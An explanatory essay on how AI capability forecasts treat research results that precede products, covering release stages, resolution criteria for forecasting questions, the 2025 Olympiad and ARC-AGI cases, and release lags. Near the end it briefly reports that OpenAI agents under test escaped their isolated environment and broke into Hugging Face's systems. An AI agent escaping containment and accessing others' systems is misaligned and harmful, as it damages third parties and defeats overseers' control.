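# How AI capability forecasts treat research results that precede any product

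## From research result to product: what a capability forecast can predict

An AI capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, or what people will be doing with them, by some date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a panel of experts gave a median forecast that an AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had released only to chosen partners. The record was still 1.5 hours unless that model is counted, in which case more than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened.

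A new AI capability usually appears first as a research result, meaning something shown in a paper, a laboratory announcement or a test, whether or not anyone outside can use the system. People who make short-horizon forecasts, which are predictions about AI that anyone can check within about three years, regularly have to decide whether such a result counts and what date to give it. The right decision depends on who will use the forecast. A company planning next year's staffing wants to know what it will be able to buy, while a government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what exists, even if only a few hundred people have access.

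### The stages a capability passes through

A capability goes through five stages, and outsiders learn something different at each. It first exists in a laboratory, and the developer then announces or publishes it. Next, chosen partners get access (restricted release), and then any customer can get access (public release). Finally, people use the system in some quantity (adoption). The release lag is the time between the laboratory stage and public release.

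While a system is still an internal model, usable only by its developer and perhaps a few invited testers, outsiders rely on rumours, hints from staff and occasional leaks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) says the magazine learned of the Mythos model from a data leak in March 2026, before Anthropic had announced anything. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR was testing an early version that same month, but METR's time horizon figures came out only in May. Employees also have limited information. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris notes that companies keep some projects from their own staff, and that an employee of one company has to wait for news of its competitors like everybody else.

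An announcement gives outsiders the developer's own account, which can be long. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card without also selling the model.

How much an announcement proves depends largely on whether outsiders can check the output. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts that in July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs and then posted them publicly. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces remarks by the mathematician Terence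 Tao, who was still wary. Tao wrote that a team of students that might miss bronze could reliably take gold if it were given more time, reworded problems or the right to submit only the best of six attempts. His objection weakens comparisons between AI systems, or between a system and a student, more than it weakens the claim that the capability exists, since the proofs were available to read. Such an announcement is good evidence that a system did something once, but poor evidence of how often it would do it again or how much that would cost.

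In a restricted release, people outside the developer begin to use the system. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, whose launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. The public can then read the partners' reports and sometimes an independent measurement, but the developer chose the partners, and the model tested may not be the one in use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, from an internal checkpoint, from the much stronger April version that the Glasswing partners received. METR labels its entry "early", so its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes probably understates the capability of the model the partners already had when METR published it.

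A model can also become unavailable after a restricted release. According to announcements on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this happened to an earlier model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls.

Public release lets anyone test a model, but some of its capabilities may stay restricted. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from using it for hacking or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "the same underlying model", with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of defenders. A forecaster who cares about cyberattack skills would therefore be wrong to treat Fable 5's release date as the date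 those skills became public. Measurement also takes time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says evaluating one model takes one to two weeks of work or more, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

Adoption is measured separately from capability, by the share of a population that uses AI, the share of organisations that do, and the revenue of the companies that sell it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gathers all of these. They can lag well behind capability, because a better model does not by itself change how an office works. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios for *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) that it takes a good deal of software and other work to turn a jump in capability into the automation of a task. By his account, programming was automated early because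 programmers' work was already in a form that suited the models, whereas he reckons other office work is ten times messier.

### Results that never become products

A capability can stop at any of these points. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, its researcher Alexander Wei called the system an experimental research model and said the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A developer may hold a model back because it is dangerous or costs too much to run. It may also fold the technique into a later system under another name, and outsiders then cannot tell exactly when the original result reached customers.

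Some research results matter a great deal without a product. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof ran to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it the next day. Nobody needed access to the model to check the proof, and number theorists can build on the theorem whether or not Anthropic sells the system that helped to prove it.

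The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is awkward for forecasters for two reasons. First, outsiders had almost no warning. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Second, a proof, however certain, is weak evidence about what else the model can do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether faster progress will follow or the skill hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

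### Benchmarks and forecasting questions

Most short-horizon forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. METR's benchmark has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A language model by itself only produces text, so to attempt these tasks it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats this until the task is done or the budget runs out. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise an old model's score.

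METR picks a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, then has the resulting agent attempt each task in a larger set six times. Its staff check the runs for cheating. They also estimate how long each task takes a human expert, in most cases by paying experts to do it. They then fit a curve on which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50% or 80%. An agent with a three-hour time horizon usually works much faster than the human, and it can't necessarily do every three-hour job, since METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work.

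Turning a benchmark into a forecasting question requires resolution criteria, the rules for settling the question. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question on a public forecasting site, includes the usual parts. It names a benchmark (Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects), a source for the ranking (the Center for AI Safety's dashboard) and a time (about 5 p.m. Eastern on the closing day). It also gives a baseline value, the best result known when the forecast is made. In early February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro held first place.

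Choosing a baseline value for a forecast involves deciding whether to count unreleased models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which the baseline on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. The baseline became 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, months before customers could use it. Two forecasters who expected the same pace of progress could give very different answers if one started from 2% and the other from 24%.

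For a quantity or a date, a forecaster often gives a median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. For an event that may or may not happen, the forecaster gives a probability. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose someone gives an 80% probability that an event will ever happen and a median date of 2028 if it does. The chance that it happens by 2028 is then half of 80%, or 40%, so reading "median 2028" as an even chance overstates it. Eli Lifland, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, describes the aggregate in one forecasting survey as the median of each forecaster's median, which shows where the middle forecaster stands but not how unsure that person was.

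### Three ways to forecast

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. The data come mostly from the public release stage, because the longest consistent series cover models that outsiders could test, but the forecast can be about a different stage. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's trend to estimate when the leading company will internally develop a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. This requires an extra assumption about how far laboratories are ahead of the public record. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) draws partly on laboratory evidence to model coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. In this model, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so a factor of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling and 5 after two. The estimate of the present factor is based partly on a survey of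 Anthropic's staff.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting numerical predictions from selected people. Some elicitations are small. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Others survey a standing panel every month, such as the panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and others in the opening case. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how that panel's organisers recruit members and pool their answers. Panellists mainly see announcements and published scores. Some work in the industry and know more, but a survey's readers usually cannot tell how much that knowledge affected the median.

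Deployment milestones are defined by commercial availability or measured use, such as the first sale of a certain kind of system or a level of revenue, so they belong to the stages of public release and adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence, for example, requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. An equally capable system that a laboratory kept secret would not meet this definition, but it would meet a feasibility milestone, which concerns what AI could do if someone chose to build it.

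### Why the choice matters most over short horizons

Suppose that release lags capability by six months. The lag is 2.5% of the span of a 20-year forecast, and forecasters who disagree by decades can ignore it. In a one-year forecast, it is half the span. If a capability is equally likely to arrive in the laboratory on any day of the year, there is a 50% chance that it arrives after June. In that case, a question about whether it exists by the end of the year resolves yes, but a question about whether the public can use it by then resolves no. The lag also affects forecasts of scores. If the best score doubles every six months, the best internal model has twice the score of the best public one, which is a large gap given that a full year of progress multiplies the score by only four.

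When a forecast's horizon is shorter than the lag between research result and product, the forecast depends mainly on companies' release decisions and little on research progress. Everything the public will be able to use in three months already exists in some laboratory, so a three-month forecast about public models is a guess about whether and when companies will release what they have. The companies' own staff are best placed to answer, but they may not be free to do so.

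The lag also changes over time. Shlegeris expects competition to push companies to release sooner in the near term, but thinks that a company well ahead of its rivals, perhaps because its own AI was speeding up its research, would feel less pressure to release at all. If the lag shrinks from six months to three over a year, the public sees fifteen months of laboratory progress in twelve. A forecaster who watches only released models will conclude that research has sped up by a quarter, even though its pace has not changed. If the lag instead grows from six months to nine, the forecaster will see only nine months of progress and report a slowdown.

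## Writing the question: which results count

In July 2025 two companies announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some forecasting questions on whether an AI would win gold that summer resolved Yes, and others resolved No. Some of the losing forecasters had judged the technology correctly but misjudged the resolution criteria. The question writer must decide how close to a product a result must be, who has to run the test, how much computing and human help the system may use, what happens if the benchmark leaks or changes, and which date to record.

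### The stage a result must reach

The most permissive wording in common use asks only for an announcement. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question of this kind, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), whose title continues "tested, and publicly announced". The full criteria appear under an older title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system has to pass four tests:

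- It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people by conversation.
- It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret.
- It must do as well as a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages.
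- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. This requirement excludes four specialised programs simply combined into one.

The question resolves on a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can do all this. An internal model therefore counts as soon as its developer describes it, even if nobody else ever uses it, and only undisclosed systems are excluded. Metaculus also has a harder question, which the prediction market Manifold copies as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, in which participants may send images and audio as well as text. Metaculus also requires a robotics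 task, the assembly of a complicated model car. In October 2025, Metaculus users predicted that the weaker milestone would be reached in October 2027 and the harder one in June 2033. Both questions accept an announcement, so the gap of more than five years comes from the difficulty of the tests, not from a requirement to release a product.

Questions about the Olympiad require a model to be closer to release. *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* counts a model that was "made publicly available or described in detail in a public paper" before the contest. An unreleased system can therefore qualify if its makers have already described it, but not if they first reveal it along with the result. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required only that some people with no connection to the laboratory had been able to run the model.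 Its creator said that the outside safety testers who had early access to OpenAI's o3-mini would qualify, though most readers would not call a model public when only invited testers can use it. AlphaProof, which Google used internally, would not have qualified. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* also restricts the kind of system, so a specialised theorem prover would not qualify even if the public could use it.

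An open-source condition is stricter still. The IMO Grand Challenge, researchers' proposal for a fair test of AI at the Olympiad, required developers to publish their system before the first day of the contest so that anyone could rerun it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was arranging a public bet on the subject with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, objected that this was a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a proposition false even though the technical capability existed. Companies seldom publish their best models, so the answer to a question with this condition depends largely on whether they choose to publish.

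Other forecasts set both looser and stricter standards. The milestones in the AI Impacts survey of researchers need only be feasible, while the Forecasting Research Institute requires general AI to be commercially available.

### Who runs the test

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to forecast the highest score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The full rules, given in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, include no condition about release. The score must be "reported by Epoch AI", the organisation that built the benchmark, and a member of the institute's staff must confirm it. If Epoch AI has no credible report, the institute settles the question with at least three outside experts in model evaluation.

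This choice lowered the baseline. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024, but LEAP's panellists saw 19%, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, because that was the best result on Epoch AI's own list in April 2025. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, it measured about 10%. OpenAI had also paid for much of the benchmark and had seen most of the problems and solutions, which is a good reason to want an independent measurement.

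An internal model can still count under LEAP's rules if its developer lets Epoch AI test it. It is less clear whether a company's own score counts if Epoch AI only repeats it. The rules' phrase "reported by" could cover such a score, so "measured by" would have been safer.

Christiano was more trusting in his rules for the wager, which appear on the page of a related Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He expected any company that attempted the contest to grade its own answers, and he would accept its conclusion if it looked defensible. By contrast, the betting site Polymarket named two outside bodies in *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a fund for open AI mathematics. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that pays for the AIMO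 Prize. Naming these judges could still leave room for argument, because neither body had promised to rule on a result that a company announced by itself.

Somebody must also decide contested cases. On the weaker Metaculus question, the author and two AI experts of his choosing take a majority vote. On Polymarket, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025), anonymous cryptocurrency traders arguing in an online chatroom sometimes make the decision. One LEAP question uses no test and asks what share of the panel will say in 2030 that progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. That will certainly produce an answer, but it measures what AI can do only indirectly, through expert opinion.

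### Time, computing and human help

Human contestants at the Olympiad get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Another Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, held the AI to the same hours but set "no other limits on the computational resources" it could use. A company could run thousands of processors in parallel and still qualify.

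The time limit would have excluded the best result of the previous year. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Google DeepMind's description of its silver-medal performance in 2024. People first translated the problems into a formal mathematical language. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Christiano's rules allowed the translation if it gave a human contestant no real help, but not the three days. If a developer did not disclose the running time and its system seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, Christiano would assume it had exceeded the limit.

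Christiano also ruled out a company trying a hundred systems and announcing the one that succeeds, which shows less than succeeding with the only system tried. He did allow a single system to divide its computing among a hundred approaches, so long as it chose the final answer by an automatic rule. The distinction is sensible, since a system that can recognise its own best proof has an ability that a lucky system lacks, but outsiders would find it very hard to police.

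### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI

Cost limits matter most for systems that improve with more spending. The best-known example is o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for five years.

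On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Early in 2025 customers could use a smaller version, o3-mini, and a research tool that ran on a version of o3, but not yet the full model.

ARC Prize's public leaderboard limited computing costs to $10,000 for a complete run. The 75.7% run fell within the limit, but the 87.5% run far exceeded it, so the foundation reported that score separately. Neither run could win the foundation's prize money, which required contestants to publish their code and run it offline on modest hardware. The foundation also had trouble working out the cost of the larger run, because an unreleased model has no price. Its estimates have ranged from roughly $3,000 to $30,000 per puzzle. A question writer who sets a spending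 limit for research results will have the same problem. A limit on running time or on the number of attempts is easier to apply.

In April 2025 OpenAI released the full o3, and ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI said this was a different model from the preview, tuned for use in products and run with less compute. Suppose a question written in January 2025 had asked whether o3 would score 75% on ARC-AGI by the middle of the year. The answer was already Yes if the question accepted any version ARC Prize had tested, but it turned out to be No if the question required the version on sale.

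The original ARC-AGI benchmark no longer separates the best models. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at less than $12 per puzzle. A harder second version appeared in March 2025. The released o3 scored under 3% on it, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. In March 2026, the foundation introduced a third version, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. A question written only about "ARC-AGI" could now refer to any of the three.

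### Leaked and altered benchmarks

A model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being able to solve the problems. The weaker Metaculus question therefore requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems are allowed. This limit is clear, but it is almost impossible to check for a model trained on much of the internet unless the developer has searched the training data and is willing to report the results.

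LEAP's rules for FrontierMath are more flexible. If evidence of contamination emerges, the institute may adjust the score or disqualify it. If Epoch AI changes the problems, other than by adding the harder fourth tier that the question already excludes, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody has reported a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because models have passed 90% and testers have lost interest, the institute will settle the question through its own inquiry. These rules cover most of what can go wrong with a benchmark over five years, but they leave much to the institute's judgment because they don't define how much contamination is too much or how large an adjustment should be.

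A new contest avoids most of the risk that a model has trained on the questions, because they have not been published before. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, which records a wager with the entrepreneur Michael Vassar, adopts a Metaculus rule that only the "most current IMO test" counts. Traders still disagreed about whether older tests should count. One argued that a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems should settle the Christiano–Yudkowsky wager early if OpenAI could confirm that o3 had never seen them. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

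Contests and data sources can also disappear. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more, and argues that its Turing test is the hardest part of the weaker Metaculus question because it is the only part with an opponent. The question can still be resolved because it asks for a test of that type, not the prize itself. Questions that depend on a specific data source can fail. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used software to write 1,499 forecasting questions, and an expert who checked 100 of them found three that had to be annulled because required data was missing. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the named sources did not publish the figures at all.

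### Which date counts

A research result can have at least four dates: when the system first had the ability, when somebody tested it, when the developer announced it and when customers could use it. The weaker Metaculus question uses the first day on which "a talk, press release, paper, or other report" publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the system is judged to qualify only later. If a company described a system in March and experts agreed in November that it met the criteria, the recorded date would be in March.

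The same kind of backdating probably explains how Metaculus settled a question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest for programming. The recorded result for *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), by a user called qumeric, is 3 February 2025, months before that year's contest. Early that February, OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reported that o3 had reached a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems. OpenAI didn't release the full o3 to customers until April, so a question about public release would have needed a later date and perhaps a different model.

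Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly disagreed over dates, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the Olympiad in July. Christiano then explained that "built" meant the software had been written, the computers existed, and somebody had chosen the version that would make the attempt. The system could be secret. If a company built it in June, tested it in July and said nothing for months, the result would still count once it became known, provided the company could persuade the two men that it had not adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

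### The Olympiad of July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025, and Google announced its own the following Monday. Willison notes that both systems scored 35 points out of 42 by completely solving the first five problems. Google had worked with the organisers and waited until the day they requested. OpenAI had acted on its own, so outsiders had to take its word for many details. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's warning that the system was not GPT-5, which the company was about to release.

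Public models were much weaker. MathArena, a project that tests them on new competitions, found that the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 31% of the points, too few even for a bronze medal. In August Google began selling a faster version of its gold-medal system and gave the gold-medal version itself to a small group of mathematicians. In Google's own tests, the faster version performed at bronze level.

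| Question | Deciding words | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* (Manifold) | "credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025" succeeded | Yes; the price reached 93% after OpenAI's statement | An announcement was enough, and the company could grade its own answers |
| *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (Manifold) | "some people unaffiliated with the lab" had been able to run it | No, on 29 July 2025 | Models that outsiders could run came nowhere near gold |
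| *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* (Polymarket) | "The resolution source is the IMO Grand Challenge" and the AIMO Prize | No, judging by final trades at 99.9 cents on the dollar | The companies' results needed confirmation from one of two named bodies |
| Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) | "open-source AI" | Still open in August 2025, with an estimate of August 2026 | Neither company had published its system |

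The most instructive case is Polymarket's, where the first sentence of the rules had the market resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal". Anyone who read only that sentence would have expected to be paid in July. But the sentence about sources made the outcome depend on what two organisations would certify rather than on what AI systems could do. More than 900 traders made about $1 million in total trades.

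The creator of the "publicly accessible" question had hoped to copy the outcome of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market, but he couldn't because the winning systems were private. A trader objected that a new paper showed gold-medal performance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The question's creator refused to count it because, he wrote, the researchers had given the model hints and had sampled one of the solutions 20 times. He added that any model would solve all six problems if the prompt contained the solutions and asked the model to repeat them. But he promised to refund Yes bettors at twice their lost winnings if somebody found a method that won gold in 2025 and then worked, unchanged and with the same models, on the 2026 problems. That is a good test for hidden human help, because nobody can tailor a method to problems that do not exist yet.

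In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), one reader thought that OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, who had given gold a higher probability. Another thought it clearly showed that the technical capability existed. Christiano had also made a prediction about the contest's hardest problem, which by his definition was the sixth in 2025. Both systems failed it, so the same week's work produced a Yes on gold and a No on the hardest problem, with no dispute about release or grading.

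A year later, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that summer's Olympiad. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) had kept the same two bodies as its sources, and its traders still gave Yes a 22% chance after the announcements.

### Strict or broad criteria

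Strict criteria protect a forecast from results that nobody can repeat. If outsiders can run a model, they will find out whether it needed hints, a hundred attempts or more money than any customer would pay. For example, anyone who expected the released o3 to match the preview's 75.7% was wrong by more than 20 percentage points. Developers also choose to announce their successes. If a question counts results on a developer's word alone, a company benefits from trying many benchmarks and publishing the best score.

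Strict rules can delay warning. Under the open-source rule, the results of July 2025 did not count. A ministry relying on such a question would have learned nothing from it in the week when two laboratories showed that general language models could write Olympiad proofs, which traders on prediction markets had thought unlikely. Strict wording also produces false negatives, because every added condition can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* addressed this trade-off before the contest. Its author knew of no verification rule that would have stopped the cheating his critics imagined and still have accepted DeepMind's 2024 silver medal, had that system kept to the time limit. He set a one-month deadline for reports and accepted that he would have to trust developers on the rest.

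Broad criteria have a limit too, because only results that companies disclose can count. One trader on the Christiano–Yudkowsky market suggested that a laboratory might keep a gold-medal system secret for longer if it believed the system was close to something more powerful. A question about announcements would then resolve late in the case where early warning would be most useful.

I think a question writer can set separate standards for evidence and access, and be strict about the first but relaxed about the second. The Olympiad suits this approach unusually well because the problems are new, the time is fixed, and experts can read the finished proofs, whether or not anybody can buy the system. A requirement for public access is worth adding when the forecast is about what the public can use, but fresh problems and independent graders are much better guards against cheating.

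A question can have careful settlement rules and still be uninformative. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished exciting results from results that would reveal something new. Afterwards, Epoch AI concluded that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had managed. Luck partly determined where the medal threshold fell between them. Whether a system wins a medal is a clean yes-or-no question, but a forecaster would have learned more from the number and difficulty of the problems solved.

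No wording removes every dispute. Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus, which employs people to check its questions, has annulled about 8% of them. Despite extensive vetting, LEAP had to drop a question about the use of AI in schools after its panellists read it in opposing ways.

### One question in two versions

Perfect scores in 2026 have made Olympiad gold too easy a target, so the example below cuts the time to a tenth of what human contestants get. The version for research results reads:

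> Will an AI system solve all six problems of the 2027 International Mathematical Olympiad, spending at most 27 minutes on each day's three problems? The answer is Yes if, by 31 August 2027, anyone publishes the system's complete solutions and running times, and either the Olympiad's coordinators or three former medallists with no tie to the developer find all six solutions correct. The developer must not change the system after the first session begins. The system must work from the official problem text, without internet access or human help, and submit one solution to each problem. It need not be available to anyone outside the developer. The date of the event is the day someone first publicly describes the result.

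The version for public release keeps all of that except the sentence on access and the sentence on dates, and puts these in their place:

> On the day before the first session, any adult in at least one country must have been able to use this same system, free or at a published price. Access by invitation, by waiting list or as a selected partner does not count, and neither does a different model sold under the same name. A person with no tie to the developer must have obtained the solutions through ordinary public access. The event date is the day that person publishes them.

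Every result that satisfies the public version also satisfies the research version, so a forecaster can subtract the public version's probability from the research version's. Someone who gives 80% to the research version and 55% to the public one is giving a 25% chance that a system will do this by the deadline but no outsider will have shown by then that a public model can.

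## How long capabilities stay inside laboratories

Anyone who gives the research version of a question a higher probability than the public version is assuming a release lag, perhaps without estimating its length. Developers rarely publish the dates needed to calculate it. For the better-documented models since 2022, the lag ranges from a few weeks to ten months, and much of that spread depends on which date is used as the start.

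### Choosing a start date

A language model develops gradually. In pretraining, the long first phase, it learns to predict text and acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, and employees often start working with an early version before this phase ends. Forecasters could measure how long a capability stays inside a laboratory from the end of pretraining, the first internal use or the first strong test score. The test score comes closest to showing that the capability exists, but its date depends on when someone ran the test and how much computing power they used.

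The lag before release is long when measured from the end of pretraining. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. But OpenAI still had to do post-training and safety testing, so the assistant that customers received did not yet exist when pretraining ended.

The start date is even less clear for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Shlegeris dates OpenAI's secret work on it to November 2023 at the latest, when it was called Q*, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. That is at least ten months, but OpenAI spent some of that time turning the research into a product, so the figure overstates how long a finished capability went unused.

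The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are much firmer because the developer published them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for harmful behaviour by the model itself, before letting staff use it widely. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, six weeks later, Anthropic published its evaluations and gave partners access. It never released Mythos Preview to the public. In June customers instead got Fable 5, one of two configurations of what Anthropic (2026) calls "a new large language model". A model of that class therefore reached the public between three and four months after internal use of Mythos Preview began.

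| Model | Start of the count | First outside access | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pretraining | Not counted here | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 or earlier, research under way | Not counted here | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Several weeks before release, version in testers' hands | Same date | 11 December 2025 | Several weeks |
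| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, internal use | 7 April 2026, partners | None; Fable 5 followed in June | 6 weeks to partners, 3–4 months to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 or earlier, delay reported | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | Days later, paying customers | At least 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | 28 August 2026, in training | None by 6 October 2026 | None by 6 October 2026 | At least 39 days |

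An average of the last column would mean little. The rows start from different events, and people looked into the history of GPT-4 and o1 because those models were important. The 39 days in the last row is a minimum because that model is still unreleased, and leaving out unreleased models would make the typical lag look shorter than it is.

### Following a score instead of a model

A forecaster who cares more about a capability than about which brand of model has it can instead measure the lag across all models. For a given score, the lag is the time from when any internal model first reached it to when any public model first did.

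The two methods can give very different lags. Tracking o3 by name gives a lag of four months, from the preview in December 2024 to the release in April 2025. But the released model scored well below the preview's 75.7% on ARC-AGI. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that score by December 2025, so the lag measured by score was between four months and a year.

A capability can also reach users before anyone discovers it. In autumn 2026 Meta announced that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the mathematicians had used an ordinary chat window, so the ability was already available to users.

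### Astra and the models behind it

An accident can delay a model's release, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI agents under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported the delay on 7 August. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause and then because of extra safety work.

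Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Outsiders had already seen some of what it could do. SiliconANGLE reports that before its public release Astra had solved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made advances in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers.

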